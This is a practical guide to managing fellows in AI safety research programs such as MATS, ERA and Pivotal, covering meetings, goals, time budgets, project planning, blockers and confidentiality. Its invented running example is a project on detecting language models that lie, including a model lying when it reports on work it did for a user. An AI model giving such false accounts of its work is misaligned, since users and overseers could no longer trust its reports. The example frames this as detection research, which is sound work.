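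Preparing for the mentor meeting is particularly valuable at MATS, where a fellow gets only 30 minutes a week with the mentor by default. A fellow who spends 20 of them describing what they did leaves ten for the mentor's judgement. Five minutes with the research manager may be enough to turn a plan to show the mentor some results into a specific question, such as whether a difference is big enough to pursue.

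A manager can sometimes ask useful questions without understanding the research in depth. Holmes says it's surprising how much you can sometimes contribute while discussing "The Project With Alice" in the abstract. A manager who knows only that the fellow has a second project and that Alice is waiting for something can still ask which project comes first, what Alice expects, and whether the fellow has told her about the delay. But that manager wouldn't know enough to notice that an experiment lacks a control, and Holmes thinks a research manager should at least understand where a project fits in the wider field.

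### Goals for the next week

ERA's managers and fellows set the next goals together. For some fellows this was crucial protection against the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. ERA's examples are the estimate that "writing this section will only take a day" and a plan to use a software library's existing implementation when the library had none.

A weekly goal is more useful if both people will be able to tell whether the fellow met it. "By Thursday, run the evaluation on 50 of the 1,000 examples and send your mentor the five strangest answers" is therefore a better goal than "Make progress on the evaluation." It also gives the mentor something to react to before the fellow runs the rest. For a policy project, the goal might be a two-page outline with three possible subquestions, which a lawyer outside the program could read in 15 minutes.

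Reviewing a goal at the next meeting matters as much as setting it. If a fellow misses a goal, the manager should find out whether the estimate was bad, something blocked the work, or the fellow decided without saying so that a different task mattered more. Each needs a different response, and in the last case the fellow may have been right. A fellow who meets every goal every week may be setting goals that are too easy. Some of ERA's fellows wished that someone had reminded them more often of the ambitious goals they started with.

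Even with weekly goals, a manager has to decide how closely to follow the work in between. Holmes offers daily meetings and written updates, which someone who struggles to start work in the morning may want. But *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders* describes a technical manager in London whose team members are unhappy about having to write updates every morning and evening and prepare slides for their weekly one-to-ones. Daily updates probably work best when the researcher has asked for them or agreed to try them for a week or two, and the manager should drop them once they stop helping.

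### Between meetings

Holmes estimates that he spent twice as long following up on a one-to-one as he did in the meeting itself. He read drafts of project plans, blog posts and papers, helped with applications for jobs, grants and PhDs, sorted out logistics, and argued for fellows' interests within MATS. He also removed anything sensitive from the meeting notes and refined them for mentors. Other MATS managers might spend the time on engineering support or reviewing code.

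Comments help a fellow more while the draft is still changing. A manager with an hour for a paper might do better to spend 20 minutes each on the outline, the first full draft, and the abstract and conclusion than to spend the whole hour correcting a finished text. The mentor can judge the method, and the manager can usually point to the paragraph where they stopped understanding. ERA's managers wrote criteria for their feedback, including "reasoning transparency", which means making clear how sure the writer is of each claim and why. Criteria like these help most when several managers comment on the same cohort's work, because fellows will compare the feedback they get.

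Informal conversations in the office and on Slack took more of the ERA managers' time than they had expected. Some fellows found these talks about the field the most valuable part of their contact with their managers. The talks varied a lot from fellow to fellow, and remote managers had fewer of them. A remote manager may therefore need to schedule some time with no agenda, which feels artificial but is better than nothing.

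When the research manager writes the reports to a fellow's mentor, the mentor gets a reliable summary and the fellow saves time. But the fellow won't have a research manager in their next job, and explaining their own progress and problems to a senior person is a skill worth practicing. Over the program, the manager could write the first few reports, then edit the fellow's drafts, and finally just check that the fellow has sent one.

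### How needs change over a program

*My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, an account by a fellow on Pivotal's nine-week program, shows how the work with one person shifts. The fellow had a legal background and wanted to study the liability of AI labs. Before the program, the research manager helped them choose a direction and look for a mentor. Three or four good candidates weren't available, and they found someone suitable only near the start. (Fellows at Pivotal now apply directly to a mentor.)

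The fellow spent the first three weeks narrowing the topic, writing subquestions and outlines, and asking outside experts for comments. In weeks three to six they circulated and revised drafts. The last three weeks were a sprint to finish the paper. The manager wasn't an expert on the topic and acted mainly as a "sounding board for execution", checking the fellow's research process, use of time and overall direction. The manager also asked how the fellow was feeling about the fellowship, though Pivotal also had a Community Health Manager for this.

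A research manager could adjust the one-to-one to each of these periods. Early on, it is often most useful to ask what the researcher has decided to leave out. In the middle, it may be more useful to ask who has read the draft, because people tend to hold work back until it's presentable. Near the end, the manager can shorten the meeting, take on small tasks for the researcher, and help them decide what to finish after the program. Most people on that Pivotal fellowship completed their projects afterwards, and the fellow wished they had known earlier that this was fine.

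Career help should come sooner than fellows expect. The Pivotal fellow was absorbed in the paper and thought a finished piece of work would make them a better candidate. They later decided this was a mistake and that they should have applied for more opportunities during the program. A manager could prevent this by raising applications in the fourth week and putting their closing dates in the same plan as research deadlines, since by the eighth week the fellow has no time and little interest in hearing about applications.

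Holmes found that managers could have more scope for research supervision in the extension phase than in the main program. The extra time also lets a manager work on problems that take longer to fix, such as a researcher's habit of starting new projects before finishing old ones.

### What six fellows cost

A MATS manager supports roughly six fellows. With Holmes's half hour of meeting and one hour of follow-up per fellow, that comes to about nine hours a week.

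ERA's managers spent between 1.5 and 4.5 hours a week on each fellow. They met the fellow for an hour and spent half an hour preparing. They also spent up to half an hour giving feedback on work, up to an hour exploring ideas and career questions, up to an hour in chance conversations, and up to half an hour messaging on Slack.

| Hours per week | Holmes, MATS London | ERA, least | ERA, most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
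| One-to-one | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Preparation | Not listed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drafts and other follow-up | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ideas and careers | Within the above | 0 | 1 |
| Chance conversations and Slack | Not listed | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Total for one fellow** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **4.5** |
| **Total for six fellows** | **9** | **9** | **27** |
| **Left from a 40-hour week** | **31** | **31** | **13** |

These are practitioners' estimates, apparently not based on time records. Holmes's total matches ERA's minimum, but he spent most of the time on follow-up, while ERA's managers spent it on the meeting. His figure also leaves out casual conversation, which surely took some time in a shared office. A sensible budget for six fellows is perhaps 15 to 20 hours a week, though some fellows will need three times as much time as others.

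The weekly figures also exclude work before and after the program. ERA's managers spent two to five hours on each fellow's theory of change beforehand and one or two hours commenting on final work afterward. For six fellows, that adds 18 to 42 hours, so a manager who goes straight from one cohort to the next will do some of it while still meeting the old cohort every week.

Follow-up is also "lumpy", as Holmes puts it. If six fellows send in drafts during the same week and each takes two hours to read, the manager needs 15 hours for meetings and follow-up instead of nine. This is most likely just before a conference deadline or the end of the program. Managers should therefore plan internal projects for the middle of a cohort or the gap between cohorts, when they have spare hours.

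Research managers can spend their remaining time on other work for the program. Holmes planned talks, socials and lab visits, helped with hiring and grant applications, set up a catering system and looked for new office space. After he became a senior research manager, he had half as many fellows and spent less than half his time on direct research management. He also held weekly one-to-ones with the managers he supervised and ran a weekly session in which the London team discussed anonymized examples of difficult situations. He found the internal projects less directly rewarding than working with fellows, but thought some might have had more impact.

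Readers can also use the estimates to check whether a job advertisement is realistic. A post with 28 hours a week for research management has room for six fellows at the top of ERA's range (4.5 hours each) or 18 at the bottom (1.5 hours each). A GovAI manager has 10 to 15 fellows, who would take 15 to 22.5 hours a week at 1.5 hours each but 45 to 67.5 hours at 4.5, so the manager has to stay close to the minimum. Supervisors can take on some of the reading, but GovAI also expects its managers to comment on research plans and outputs and to run events and workshops. An extra half hour of reading per fellow would add as much as 7.5 hours a week.

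Before accepting a job, an applicant can do the same calculation by asking how many fellows they would manage and what other work they would have in the final month. Some programs put three or four fellows on each project and give one manager about five projects. With 15 to 20 fellows, the manager will probably have to meet most of them in groups and will find it harder to notice when one is struggling.

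### How the weekly work goes wrong

A one-to-one can easily become a status report, in which the fellow lists what they did and the manager writes it down. This is especially tempting when the manager also has to send the mentor a summary and can use the meeting to collect material for it. The notes usually show the problem. If three weeks of them contain only completed tasks, with no change of plan, request for help or disagreement, the meetings are probably not very useful. Another sign is that the manager learns about a serious problem from the mentor, or in a chance conversation, a day after the fellow said in a one-to-one that everything was fine.

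The simplest remedy is to have the fellow write a status update in the shared document beforehand, so that the meeting can start with whatever looks uncertain. If a fellow has an attentive mentor and clear goals and keeps meeting those goals, a 15-minute meeting is enough, and the manager can offer the rest of the half hour to someone else.

Managers can also treat the meetings as interruptions to their real work. ERA says new managers often make this mistake, trying to fit managing in between other commitments. Internal projects make it worse because they have deadlines and visible results, while a fellow whose draft comes back four days late will often say nothing. A manager with this problem keeps moving one-to-ones, or opens the previous week's notes only after the meeting has begun. If a fellow asks to move a meeting, perhaps to have another day to finish a result, the manager should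 usually agree. A manager who can't find nine hours a week for six fellows needs fewer fellows or fewer projects.

The third failure is managing everyone the same way. ERA's managers found that fellows' needs varied widely, and they talk about learning to "adjust the seat" for each person. Some fellows liked a hands-off manager, while others wanted more structure and clearer expectations. One felt their manager wasn't very invested in the project, apparently because of a mismatch in worldview or culture.

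This can be hard for the manager to see, because asking everyone the same questions in the same order feels fair. A manager might notice that a confident fellow's answers are getting shorter every week, or that an anxious one agrees to every goal and then misses half of them. Google's *Managers empower your team* warns that too much oversight can feel like micromanagement while too little can set someone up to fail. It says the right amount may change as the person's skills develop, and advises managers to discuss it with them. In a fellowship, this could happen in the second or third week, since asking in the final survey only helps the next cohort. The manager could ask what to do more of, what to stop doing, and whether the meeting is the right length.

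## Helping researchers plan, change or stop a project

A fellow can meet every weekly goal and still spend ten weeks on a project that never had much chance of working. The fellow and mentor usually choose the project, or on a permanent team, the research lead does. A research manager can help them choose carefully and notice early if they chose badly.

The amount of scoping left to the manager depends on the program. Pivotal switched to having applicants apply directly to mentors, which it expected would give fellows well-scoped projects from the start. GovAI fellows still have two weeks to choose a project, so a manager who doubts a project's size should say so then.

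### What someone outside the field can add

ERA's managers sometimes knew little about a fellow's subject. They worked from the fellow's own proposal, asked open-ended questions and pointed the fellow to people and reading that could fill the gaps.

The abstract discussions that Holmes describes in *About my Job* work by prompting the fellow to think about priorities, collaboration and their own uncertainties, which come up in every project. A manager who asks "Which of these three experiments would you drop if you had only two weeks?" doesn't need to understand the experiments, because the fellow does. A mentor who knows the field may also fill in a missing step in the fellow's explanation without noticing, which an outsider can't do. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* describes something similar in Pivotal's peer feedback sessions, where comments from non-lawyers showed which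 parts of a fellow's explanation were unclear.

Managers also see more projects than most researchers do. According to *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, by someone who managed six research groups on the MARS program, a manager with five groups learns about common mistakes in three months that a researcher would take over a year to see. The essay was written to persuade researchers to take such jobs, and five groups is a small sample. Still, a manager who has watched two groups lose two weeks to badly labelled data will probably ask the next group about its labels in the first week.

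There is some disagreement about how far this goes. Research managers at MATS, describing their work for potential applicants, write that friendliness isn't enough and that a manager needs relevant knowledge and research experience to give helpful feedback. Holmes is probably right about asking questions, but his colleagues are probably right that judging the answers takes this background. If a fellow says that an experiment doesn't need a control, a manager without it can only suggest checking with the mentor. Among ERA's fellows, some said the manager's knowledge of the subject profoundly shaped their project, while others needed it less. Most found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance with their mentor than with their manager.

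### From a theory of change to a dated plan

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A fellow has ten weeks to study lie detection in language models. The fellow is using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and wants to know whether a probe that detects lies in short question-and-answer exchanges also detects them in longer tasks, such as when a model reports on work it did for a user.

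The manager starts by asking for the project's theory of change. Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, written for student researchers, recommends setting one out at the start because this makes the plan easier to improve and update. The fellow might say that if the probe works on long tasks, an AI company could run it on its models, catch one that lies about its work, and correct it before it causes serious harm. Even a manager who knows nothing about probes can ask who would run this one and whether the fellow has spoken to anyone in that position. The manager leaves it to the mentor to judge whether a probe could be reliable enough.

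According to MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), scholars in the summer 2024 cohort had to write a two-to-five-page plan covering the threat they hoped to reduce, their theory of change, the main ways the project might fail, and their planned activities. MATS estimated that this would take five to eight hours. It graded the plans out of 100, with 40 points for the theory of change, 40 for activities and outputs, and 20 for the threat. But the mentor's assessment remained the main test of whether a scholar could continue into the extension.

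MATS promised feedback on scholars' plans by the end of the summer program, when it could be too late to change much. Comments on a draft from the mentor or research managers, whom MATS suggested consulting, would have been more useful. MATS also modelled the plan on a grant application, which gives scholars a reason to sound more confident than they are, although the grading rewarded them for stating their uncertainties. A manager could ask to see a rough page before the scholar starts thinking about funders.

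Once the purpose is clear, ERA's "Five W's and an H" are good questions for working out the scope. The table applies them to the invented project.

| ERA's question | The fellow's first answer | Who can judge the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should be involved? | Me and my mentor | Mentor; the manager can suggest and introduce others |
| What does success look like? | A paper showing that the probe works on long tasks | Mentor on the evidence, manager on whether it fits in ten weeks |
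| When is the project due? | Week ten | Manager |
| Where might the fellow go for help? | My mentor | Manager, who may know an engineer down the hall |
| Why does this project matter? | Companies could catch models that lie | Mentor; the manager can say if the reasoning is hard to follow |
| How should the fellow approach it? | Train the probe on short exchanges, then test it on long tasks | Mentor |

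The answer about success needs the most work, because the fellow hasn't said what they will have if the probe fails. A better answer would be to aim for a paper showing whether the probe works, with enough evidence to be useful either way. The manager can point this out, but the mentor has to say how much evidence a negative result needs.

The manager and fellow can then work back from the end date. If writing takes weeks eight and nine, and the final talk and corrections take week ten, the fellow has seven weeks for experiments. They might spend the first two collecting examples of lies in long tasks, the third training the probe, and the fourth getting a first result, which leaves three weeks to follow it up.

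Either of the bad estimates ERA's managers reported could ruin this schedule, but they need different remedies. When a fellow says that writing a section "will only take a day", the manager can ask how long the last one took and whether the day includes responding to comments. If five sections take three days each instead of one, the draft will be ten working days late. The other estimate wrongly assumed that a library implementation existed, and allowing more time wouldn't have fixed that. The manager should ask whether the fellow has opened or run everything the plan takes from someone else, such as a dataset. If any of it doesn't exist, the mentor should help choose a substitute, since the substitute may change the method.

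MATS also asked scholars how their timeline might change if the planned work was unsuccessful. The invented fellow could write down in week one what they will do if the probe is no better than guessing by the end of week four. They will find this easier to decide before they have put a month into the project. *Project management*, from emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, similarly recommends that its researchers and their outside partner discuss at the start of a project how they will jointly decide on changes of approach or scope, and how they will record them. A fellow, mentor and manager could do this in one short meeting, and some of ERA's fellows wanted more meetings with both anyway.

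### The assumption most likely to fail

Researchers may discover late in a project that it depends on something they never tested. *Six research pitfalls and how to avoid them* recommends breaking the research into simple claims, identifying the critical assumptions behind each one, and checking those assumptions early with experts.

For the invented project, the list might include that the model lies often enough in long tasks to provide examples, that the fellow can tell a lie from an honest mistake, and that the probe responds to lying and not to something that accompanies it. The rest of the project depends on having real lies to detect, and the fellow could check for these in a day or two by reading fifty of the model's reports. The manager can therefore suggest doing this in week one, though the fellow may well prefer to start with the probe because it is more interesting.

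The same reasoning helps with prioritizing in general. ERA advises managers to put the most important task ahead of easier ones, and its fellows said their managers helped them choose between ideas. The manager can ask which result would change the rest of the plan and start with the work that produces it. The mentor knows better than the manager which assumptions tend to fail in the field and what would count as a fair test.

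By this point the fellow probably has a question that neither they nor the manager can settle, such as whether a false statement counts as a lie if the model seems to believe it. The manager can help the fellow prepare two possible answers, say which one the fellow prefers, and explain how each would affect the data they collect. The fellow then takes this to the mentor. The manager should leave the decision to the mentor, but can check the following week that the fellow has changed the plan to match it.

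On a permanent team, the question goes to the research lead, who can also decide that another project should come first. The manager then works out who will do the work and which deadlines have to move.

### Why early support needs criticism

Holmes's warning about uncritical support concerns uninformative experiments, whose results wouldn't change what the fellow does next. For example, the hypothetical fellow might train the probe on five more sets of short exchanges. The scores would probably look good, and a supportive manager might congratulate the fellow each week, but the scores wouldn't show whether the probe works on long tasks.

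A research manager's help with planning matters most in the early weeks because later work builds on early choices. A fellow who picks an unsuitable dataset in week one may have code and half a draft that depend on it by week five. Praise can make the problem worse, because a fellow who is new to research may mistake the manager's encouragement for a judgment that the plan is sound.

Holmes is drawing on his own experience, but ERA's anonymous survey of its fellows partly supports him. Fellows said a supportive manager's questions about their ideas and plans were very valuable in refining their projects, though less satisfied fellows may not have answered the survey. ERA's managers also spent time building fellows' confidence, for instance by pointing to work the fellows had already done. A manager can question a plan and build confidence in the same meeting, since fellows usually find criticism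 easier to take from a manager they trust.

A good question to ask about any planned experiment is "What will you do differently if it comes out the other way?" If the fellow has no answer, they should probably run a different experiment. But they may have a good reason to run it anyway that the manager hasn't understood, such as checking that the code works, and then the manager should let them run it.

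### No result by week four

Suppose the hypothetical fellow read only ten of the model's reports in week one, thought they looked fine and went on to train the probe. By the end of week four, the probe detects lies in short exchanges but does no better than chance on long tasks. The fellow has spent the past week adjusting the probe's settings.

The manager could ask:

- Does the probe fail on long tasks, or have you not tested it properly yet?
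- What did you try this week, and what did each attempt rule out?
- What have you told your mentor?
- What could you write up if nothing improves?
- How many weeks of experiments do you have left? (The answer is three, since the last three weeks are for writing and the talk.)

Avery Griffin, a former research manager at MATS, writes that in a 30-minute conversation a manager needs to find out what people are thinking but not saying. For example, a fellow may have decided days ago that the project won't work, but not want to tell the mentor who proposed it.

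There are at least two possible explanations for the failure. The model may rarely lie in long tasks, and most of the "lies" in the fellow's data may be honest mistakes. Or the lies may be real, and the probe may have learned something specific to short exchanges. The fellow can find out by reading the fifty reports, so the manager suggests doing this before the next mentor meeting instead of adjusting the probe for another week. If the mentor can answer a message before then, the fellow should also ask whether there is a better test.

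What the fellow finds will make some options more sensible than others.

| Option | What the fellow would do | When it makes sense | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | Test the probe on one kind of long task | That kind contains enough clear lies | Fellow, advised by the mentor |
| Change | Study why the probe fails on long tasks, with the same data and code | The lies are real and the probe misses them | Fellow, if the mentor agrees |
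| Stop | Write a short account of what went wrong and join another project | The model hardly ever lies in these tasks, and new data would take too long | Fellow, advised by the mentor and manager; a mentor must agree to the new project |

The manager leaves these decisions to others but can make sure that somebody makes them. If the fellow chooses in week five, there is still time for any of the three options. By week seven, the fellow will be able to do little except write up the existing work.

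There is also a good case for patience. Experiments often fail for weeks before they work, and a manager who mostly hears about them in weekly meetings can't easily tell a slow project from a hopeless one. The mentor may know that probes like this usually need many attempts. Carrying on is reasonable if the fellow or mentor can say what another week would settle. If last week's attempts ruled nothing out and next week's are more of the same, the manager should push for a decision. The mentor isn't always neutral, since they may have suggested the idea or may need the result for their own work.

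The theory of change is also useful if the fellow changes the project. ERA found that having one made it easier to see which assumptions had been wrong and where to start again. In this case, companies would still want to catch models that lie, but the assumption that their lies in short exchanges resemble their lies in long tasks looks doubtful. Studying why the probe fails would therefore serve the original purpose.

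The fellow could also change what they produce. The Pivotal fellow came to think that a memo to members of parliament or a manual for policymakers might be more useful to its readers than an academic paper. For the probe project, a short post showing how easily honest mistakes get into datasets of lies might help other researchers more than a thin paper would.

The manager should also check who else needs to know about a change to the project. MATS told its 2024 scholars that some deviation from their research plans was fine, but that those who changed their project significantly during the extension might need to contact the grantmaker. A possible extension can tempt everyone to put off deciding whether to change or stop a project. Pivotal offers up to six months of extension funding for strong projects, but a project without a result or a clear next question isn't in a good position to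 get it.

### Overstepping and holding back

A manager who helps this much with planning can end up directing the research. One sign is that the fellow explains a scientific choice to the mentor by saying the research manager wanted it. Another is that the mentor first learns of a new research question from the manager's weekly summary.

According to *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders*, poor managers specify tasks and methods in too much detail without explaining the reasons. It recommends being clear about the reasons and flexible about the tasks. In the invented case, the manager could explain that the fellow needs to know whether the lies are real before spending more time on the probe, and let the fellow decide how to check. If the manager instead sends a list of fifty reports and a scoring sheet, the fellow may just score the reports and miss a better test.

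According to the same essay, researchers on a healthy team report negative results promptly, suggest their own directions, offer several interpretations of an experiment and disagree openly with their manager. If a fellow used to do these things and now just asks what to do next, the manager may be too involved. The same may be true if a fellow's project is always exactly on schedule, particularly if the manager tends to be pleased by this.

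Holding back for too long is harder to notice because nothing happens. The manager's notes may show it, for instance if "get first result" has been the goal for three weeks in a row with a new date each time. The notes may also contain a doubt from week two that the manager never raised, perhaps assuming the mentor had already thought of it. Mentioning it would take a minute, and the mentor can dismiss it if it's wrong.

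Managers can also make projects too small. A manager who doesn't know the field can nearly always suggest doing less, but needs more knowledge to suggest something more ambitious. After one fellow's ambitions didn't match their manager's, ERA concluded that clearer and more consistent communication about goals, with more room for feedback, might have helped.

One way to plan a project is to write down two versions of it in the first week: the smallest one the fellow would be satisfied with, and the one they would attempt if everything went well. The manager can use the smaller version to check the schedule, and bring up the larger one whenever the work goes faster than planned. If the manager and the fellow disagree about which version to aim for, the fellow should ask the mentor, who can better judge whether the larger one is realistic.

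## Clearing obstacles between researcher, mentor and organization

A fellow with a sound plan can still lose a week because the code won't run, the mentor hasn't replied, or they have hardly slept. These are all blockers, things that stop a researcher from taking the next step. Fellows tend to describe them in the same words ("it's been slow"), but an engineer can fix the first, only the mentor can fix the second, and the third may need a doctor, so the manager has to find the cause before offering help.

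### Finding out what is wrong

Avery Griffin took part in MATS as a researcher before becoming a research manager there. In MATS's recruiting post for the job, Griffin describes fellows who were very anxious at the start of the program and says that drawing out unspoken needs in a 30-minute meeting is a rare skill.

Griffin doesn't explain how to do this, but a fellow from the winter 2023-24 cohort told Rocket and colleagues about getting this help from a manager. The manager kept asking questions to find out exactly what was slowing the fellow down, and in one of these conversations the fellow realized they were almost always short of sleep.

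Asking about a particular day, as in "What did you do on Tuesday?", usually gets a more useful answer than "How is it going?" A fellow who spent Tuesday waiting for a job to run has a different problem from one who rewrote the same script three times, or one who can't remember what they did. The manager should also notice what the fellow has stopped mentioning, such as a teammate who came up every week until recently.

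A manager can easily guess wrong about what someone is thinking, so it's better to say the guess aloud ("You sound unsure about this direction, is that right?") and accept the answer if it's no. Jeffrey Heninger, another MATS manager, says that some fellows benefit most from detailed discussion of their topic, others from help with scheduling, and others from having someone to talk to about their feelings. If it isn't obvious which a fellow wants, the manager can ask.

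The waiting times in this table are only suggestions.

| Cause | What the fellow might say | What the manager does first | When to pass it on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | "Still debugging", for the second week | Asks what they have ruled out and who has solved this before | After a day or two without a new idea, to an engineer, or to the mentor if the method is in doubt |
| Computing power or access | "I'm waiting for approval" | Finds out how much they need, by when, and who approves it | At once, to whoever controls the budget |
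| Absent or unclear mentor | "I think she wants me to start again" | Helps the fellow write one clear question | After two missed meetings or an unanswered message, to the program's leaders |
| Conflict in a team | "I'll just do his part myself" | Hears each person separately | At once for bullying or harassment, otherwise if an agreement breaks down |
| Low motivation or poor health | Very little, or "I'm fine" | Asks about sleep, workload and what has changed | As soon as the problem looks medical |

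### Technical problems and computing power

Fellows in MATS's 2024 extension phase had trouble mostly with research methods and the details of machine learning code, and less with basic programming. Many worked things out by trial and error. Most of them saw this as a natural part of research, according to MATS's retrospective, but others wanted more help, such as pair programming. A manager can ask what a fellow plans to try next. A fellow who still has ideas is probably learning from trial and error, but one who has run out needs someone else's help.

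Finding that person doesn't require technical knowledge. In the same extension phase, some fellows were building on an earlier fellow's research without knowing about them, and MATS thinks an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. It thinks such introductions are feasible when one manager handles both projects but difficult across whole cohorts. In week one, a manager could send colleagues a two-line description of each new project and ask whether anyone has seen something similar.

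Getting computing power is more of an administrative problem. One manager helped set up a winter fellow's cloud computing. Asking about computing needs every week, as MATS did in its 2023 pilot, is useful because approval can take time. A fellow who will need four times their usual budget in week six should say so by week three. MATS has since advertised a specialized role for its computing needs, probably because managers had too much of this work to handle between meetings.

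Managers also argue for their fellows within the program, as Holmes did in *About my Job*. But if two fellows want the same processors, the one with the more persuasive manager may get them, so someone who manages neither fellow should decide.

### Mediating between fellow and mentor

Some fellows who think their mentor is neglecting them have a mentor whose style differs from what they expected. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that about half of that cohort's fellows had a mentor who discussed only the high-level details of projects, while the other half had one who engaged more with the implementation. A fellow who expected comments on their code may be disappointed by a mentor who intended to discuss only the high-level details.

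The manager can check what the mentor promised. For the winter 2023-24 program, each MATS mentor wrote a statement for applicants about how they worked. One team at New York University offered a weekly one-hour meeting for each project, detailed comments on drafts, and Slack replies typically within 48 hours. If a fellow on that team has waited a week for a reply, the manager can tell them it's reasonable to ask again.

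Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, describes helping fellows and mentors communicate as part of the "bread and butter" of the job. Fellows should usually raise problems themselves, with the manager's help in wording them. Suppose a mentor has said that a result needs to be "more rigorous", and the fellow has spent nine days rerunning everything. The manager could suggest a short message that the mentor can answer quickly: "I can add a second dataset or repeat the runs with different random seeds. I'd do the seeds first. Is that what you meant?"

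If that doesn't work, the manager can offer to join the next meeting. The manager should also ask for the mentor's version before deciding who is at fault, because the fellow may have twice ignored clear advice from the mentor.

Sometimes a researcher and mentor don't suit each other. In summer 2023, MATS fellows occasionally moved to a mentor who fit their interests better. Moving in week two causes little disruption, but by week seven the fellow would have to start a new project with almost no time left, so finding a second adviser is usually more sensible.

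### What the manager does for the mentor

Holmes wanted mentors to spend their time with fellows on the research while managers handled everything else. He edited his meeting notes for mentors, helped fellows prepare demonstrations of their results, and planned milestones for a mentor's whole group. He also lists running or joining project management sessions as something a research manager can do for a mentor.

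Removing sensitive details from the notes takes some judgement. In the invented examples below, the mentor learns everything they need to plan around but not the private reasons behind it.

| What the fellow told the manager | What the mentor's note says |
| --- | --- |
| "My partner and I split up, so I only finished half the runs." | Half the runs are done. The rest should be ready on Thursday. |
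| "I don't see the point of the second baseline, but I don't want to look stupid." | Would like to discuss what the second baseline is for. (The fellow has agreed to this.) |
| "I have a job interview next week." | Away on Wednesday. |

A note to the mentor can leave out the reason for a delay but has to mention the delay, or the mentor will soon stop trusting the notes.

Ethan Perez, the mentor in the 2023 pilot, said that the notes gave him "almost all of the value" of his individual check-ins with fellows. His only complaint was that the notes hadn't started sooner. This is one mentor's view, and he helped design the arrangement. There is also a risk that a busy mentor who gets that much from a note may start to skip the meeting.

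If the note reaches the mentor the day before the meeting, the fellow can open with the decision they need. Afterward, the manager can ask the fellow what the mentor decided. If the answer is vague, the fellow can write to the mentor that day to confirm the decision, instead of finding out a week later that they misunderstood.

### Why managers matter more when mentors are away

During its 2024 extension phase, which ran from April to July with 36 fellows, MATS offered everyone research management by default. It found managers more helpful than in the main program, largely because mentors engaged less and fellows had to be more independent.

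An attentive mentor sets priorities, notices when a fellow drifts and creates deadlines by expecting to see something each week. When the mentor appears only once a month, nobody does these things unless the research manager does. MATS found that the mentors who were less valuable to its alumni generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. ERA also thought differences in mentors' involvement and availability helped explain why its fellows valued their managers so differently.

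The evidence for the extension finding is thin, though. Sixteen fellows, most of them based in the London office, answered the survey at the end of the phase, and 18 took part in a follow-up about five months after the program. MATS staff wrote the retrospective. The managers were also more involved in projects and helped more with conference papers than in the previous extension, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra management and not from the mentors' absence.

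A manager doesn't replace scientific supervision. A manager without the right background could keep a fellow on schedule for three months towards a result that a specialist would have questioned. When the mentor is mostly absent, one of the manager's most useful jobs is to find someone else who can judge the science, perhaps a former fellow or another researcher in the office. ERA makes this easier by choosing managers who are active researchers, and the ERA FAQ says they give research feedback where their expertise overlaps with the project.

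Former extension fellows advised newcomers to plan for their mentor's absence and discuss in advance how much support to expect. The manager could put this on the agenda for the last meeting of the main program. The fellow needs to know how often they will meet with the mentor, how long the mentor normally takes to reply, and what the fellow may decide alone if no reply comes.

Some fellows won't ask for help even then. MATS found that junior fellows with little experience of being managed were unsure how to use their research managers, and suggested that managers give more explicit guidance. Fellows also asked for more proactive contact so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". Opt-in help reaches people unevenly. In summer 2023, when MATS's coaching was voluntary, 11 of the 60 fellows never booked a meeting and ten used half of the coaching hours. Fellows who work remotely with a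 silent mentor are the easiest to miss, and almost half of the 2024 extension fellows were remote.

### Conflicts between fellows

Each research group on the MARS program has one mentor and three or four fellows. If one fellow stops contributing, the others each have a third or half more work, depending on the size of the group. They often say nothing, because they like the person or expect to need a reference from the same mentor.

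The manager can start by asking each person separately who agreed to do what. People who disagree about each other's attitude can often agree on that. If they never divided the work clearly, the manager can bring them together to do it now, with names and dates, and to settle the order of authors before anyone has written much. If one of them broke a clear agreement, the manager should find out why, since the reason could be illness.

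A manager who is a co-author or a close friend of one of the fellows should ask a colleague to mediate, or the Community Manager if the program has one. Cases of harassment or bullying should go to whoever handles complaints for the program and should not be mediated, because a mediator treats both sides as having something to concede.

### Whose side the manager is on

Holmes thinks a research manager's core responsibility is to the fellows. But a manager at MATS also writes to mentors and helps the program track how engaged fellows are. At GovAI, managers also grade applications, and a former fellow may well apply for something else there.

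MATS's earlier coaching service, Scholar Support, kept what fellows said from evaluators, including mentors. Rocket and colleagues explain that fellows can be reluctant to show mentors problems because mentors assess them for places in the extension phase. When MATS moved to research management, the person hearing about these problems began to report to one of the evaluators. MATS said it would summarize information for mentors with the fellow's consent.

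A manager's notes could affect a fellow's future even if nobody asked for the manager's opinion. For the extension after summer 2023, the MATS executive team relied mainly on mentors' endorsements, grades for research plans, and whether the fellow had outside funding. It accepted 25 of 33 applicants. A mentor who had read eight weekly notes about missed goals might well have written a weaker endorsement.

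In MATS's pilot, managers asked for feedback about mentors every week. If a mentor has only two or three fellows, removing a fellow's name from a complaint does little to hide who made it, and the fellow knows this. The manager could wait until several fellows have raised the same point, or ask the fellow how they would like to word it.

Keeping everything fellows say secret would be simpler, but it would prevent the organization from fixing problems that several fellows share. If three fellows each say in confidence that their mentor cancels most meetings, and the manager tells nobody, the organization may assign the same mentor to the next cohort.

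Giving fellows a separate person to confide in solves part of this problem. MATS used its Community Manager that way. Its summer 2023 retrospective called keeping community health separate from evaluation "essential", but its retrospective on the winter cohort promised to do so only "when appropriate". The new wording may only recognize that some cases, such as a danger to other fellows, can't be kept separate. Small programs that can't afford a separate person could at least keep research managers out of decisions about their own fellows.

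### What to agree at the start

MATS's published principles are consent, the removal of sensitive matter and some separation from evaluation. A fellow would still want to know what counts as sensitive and who decides. The manager can settle this in the first meeting, ideally in writing:

- **The mentor** gets progress, blockers and requests. The fellow sees each note before it goes out and can ask for changes.
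- **The program** learns about attendance, whether the project is on track, and problems that several fellows share, without names where possible.
- **Health, family matters, job applications and opinions of the mentor** stay with the manager unless the fellow agrees to share them.
- **Serious danger to anyone, harassment, and security breaches** are exceptions. The manager tells as few people as possible, and tells the fellow first if that is safe.
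- **Selection** needs a plain answer. If the program will ask the manager for an opinion about an extension or a future job, the fellow should know before confiding anything.

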